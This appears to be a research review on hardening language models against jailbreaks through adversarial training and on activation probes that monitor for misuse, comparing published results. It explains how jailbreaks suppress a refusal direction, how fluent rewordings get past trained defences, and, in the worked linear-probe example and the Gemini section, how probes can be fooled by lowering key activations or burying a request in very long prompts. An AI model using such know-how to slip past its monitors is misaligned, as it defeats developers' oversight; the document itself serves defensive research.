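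They also tested a version of Llama 3 trained with latent adversarial training. A simple text attack never worked on it, but it still complied 91% of the time when they changed its activations directly. Training on changed activations had therefore protected the model better against this text attack than against other changes to its activations. This is a problem for models whose weights anyone can download, but a user who can only type prompts cannot make such changes.

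### Ordinary wording still gets through

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), shows the most serious limit. Embedding training protects a small region around each training request, but people can ask for the same thing in many other ways. Hu and colleagues generated fluent, varied prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given the answer. They then compared several defences on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3:

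| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Fluent prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Fluent prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Fluent prompts plus CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding changes with real adversarial prompts, arguing that relying on either alone hinders generalisation. It did better than CAT, but fluent prompts still succeeded 77% of the time.

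The last two rows show two different weaknesses. Training on fluent prompts alone protected the model against other fluent prompts but hardly against random variations of a request, while CAT alone did the opposite. Combining them, which Hu and colleagues call distributional adversarial training, protected the model against both.

Most of its advantage comes from a fairly easy test, though, because the same method generated the fluent prompts for training and testing. Against GCG and PAIR, which its training did not include, it did about as well as CAT on Llama 3. It was clearly better than CAT against PAIR on a larger Qwen model, where the attack's success rate fell from 14% to 0%. Both methods also made Llama 3 answer fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests, 46% instead of 66%.

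Variety helped, as it did for Android malware. Raising the number of fluent prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of fluent prompts from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness also mattered, since sixteen ineffective prompts per request gave less protection than a single effective one.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that latent adversarial training simulates too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. The paper's method doesn't aim for one prescribed harmful answer, and it produces more varied harmful responses to train against.

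### Why did this work when it failed for malware?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explained their malware result by direction and aggressiveness. The unrealistic changes pointed elsewhere and were far smaller than the realistic ones.

Some evidence suggests that direction matters in language models too. Researchers can compute a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) does this with 100 pairs of requests and the activations at layer 14 of 32. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) compared this direction with the shifts caused by four kinds of jailbreak and concluded that jailbreaks generally work by suppressing it. If embedding changes also suppress it, training on them would block a mechanism that many jailbreaks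 share. Android and Windows malware detectors have no obvious equivalent, since a program can look harmless in many unrelated ways.

But a jailbreak succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse, so some movement away from the refusal direction is nearly automatic. A better test would compare the changes found during training with the shifts that jailbreaks cause, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did for malware. Mishra and colleagues also found that similar behaviour can come from different activations. As they added examples to a prompt, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

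The idea that the changes in training and in the attack must be of similar size fits this case poorly. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles, swapping one token for the other moves the embedding by 1.41 average lengths. CAT usually allows moves of only 0.05 to 0.1 average lengths per token. Even if every token in a 20-token prompt moves by 0.05, the total L2 distance is 0.22, much less than a single swap. Yet CAT protected models against GCG, which adds a whole string of tokens.

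Larger perturbations during training help up to a point. Xhonneux and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ made models more robust but less useful. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on adversarial strings of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. But when Hu and colleagues removed the size limit from CAT and restricted only the number of search steps, fluent prompts still worked 88% of the time.

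The contrast with malware is smaller than the 2024 results suggested. Many of the attacks in those tests kept the original request and added something to it, so they stayed close to the training examples in meaning, if not in distance. Most of the protection disappeared when the wording changed more thoroughly. Training on impossible changes probably helped because of a shared refusal mechanism, but the narrow set of training requests limited the benefit.

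### A linear probe in numbers

All of this training hardens the model that answers the user, but doesn't by itself harden a monitor, which is a separate classifier with its own weak spots. If the monitor reads the model's activations, developers should retest it after such training, because the activations may have changed.

This kind of monitor, called an activation probe, is a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses one for its first screening.

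The simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a list of weights $w$, averages the results over all $n$ tokens, and adds a constant $b$:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j + b$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token. Suppose there are only three, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, and that the probe raises an alarm when $s$ is above 0. A three-token prompt might give:

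| Token | Activations | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.0 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.1, 0.6) | 2.2 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |

The average is 1.13, so $s$ is 0.13 and the alarm goes off.

JSMA must recompute a deep network's derivatives for every input. For a linear probe, the derivatives are the weights divided by the number of tokens, and the weights are the same for every input. Anyone who can read the weights can see that the first number matters most. Lowering it by 0.2 for every token would reduce $s$ by 0.4 and prevent the alarm.

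Someone who only writes prompts can't do this, because they choose words and the model's layers turn those words into activations. A new wording changes all three numbers together. For example, it might change their averages by −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. The first number falls as intended, but $s$ rises by 0.1. Malware authors face the same kind of side effects when they edit a program. An outsider also can't normally see the weights or the activations.

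This makes JSMA's approach impractical but doesn't make the probe safe. An attacker can still evade the probe with any harmful prompt that scores low, whatever activations it produces, so developers have to test probes on prompts unlike those in the training data.

### From synthetic text to real conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3, using only text GPT-4o wrote, and tested them on six other data sets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and red-teaming prompts.

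The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

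McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter, with a language model checking the uncertain cases. Further training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe will be used noticeably improved its performance. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model, although the language models didn't get the same extra training.

The real task would probably be harder than these tests. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, and the researchers removed cases it rated ambiguous. Few people in these data sets were trying to hide anything from a monitor. In about a hundred difficult hand-written prompts, individual words and the tone of a message could cause the probe to err in either direction.

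### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind on people who are trying to misuse a model. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work.

The training data contained short prompts and conversations with several turns. Except in one comparison, it contained no long prompts, and it never contained jailbreaks or red-team prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and, in the last column, the share of ordinary long prompts that it flagged:

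| Detector | Short prompts | Several turns | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Red-team prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 14% | 63% | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 36% | 88% | 2% | 43% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 29% | 1% | 3% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 44% |
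| Selected probe | 9% | 26% | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 9% | 14% | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in the test's long prompts, which had around 900,000 tokens, because it averages the weighted sums of all the tokens. If the three tokens in the example came with 97 others that each had a weighted sum of 0, the average would drop from 1.13 to 0.03, and the probe would not raise an alarm.

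An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but the signal still gets lost in a very long prompt. Using only the highest scores solves this but causes false positives, because a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain something suspicious. That version missed almost nothing but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

The selected probe compromises between averaging and taking a maximum by computing a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest one. It missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, without having been trained on long prompts. Training on them worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. McKenzie and colleagues had found that averages and attention worked better than maximums, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a harmful request can be one sentence in a huge document.

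A better probe design helped much less with the red-team prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written by disguising known attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of them, only slightly fewer than the linear probe. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included synthetic examples of these. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs varied training data as well as a good design.

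The red-team test was also fairly mild. The researchers tried letting the attacker keep revising its prompts after feedback, but this worked no better than disguising each attack once, so they used the simpler version. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash helped more. When the probe passed Gemini the 8% of cases it had classified with the least confidence, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

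Both teams improved their probes with better designs and more suitable text, not with perturbed activations, so their results don't show whether latent adversarial training would also harden a probe. The closest evidence comes from the news classifier in *HotFlip*, which gained much less protection from training with noise in the embeddings than from training on altered text.
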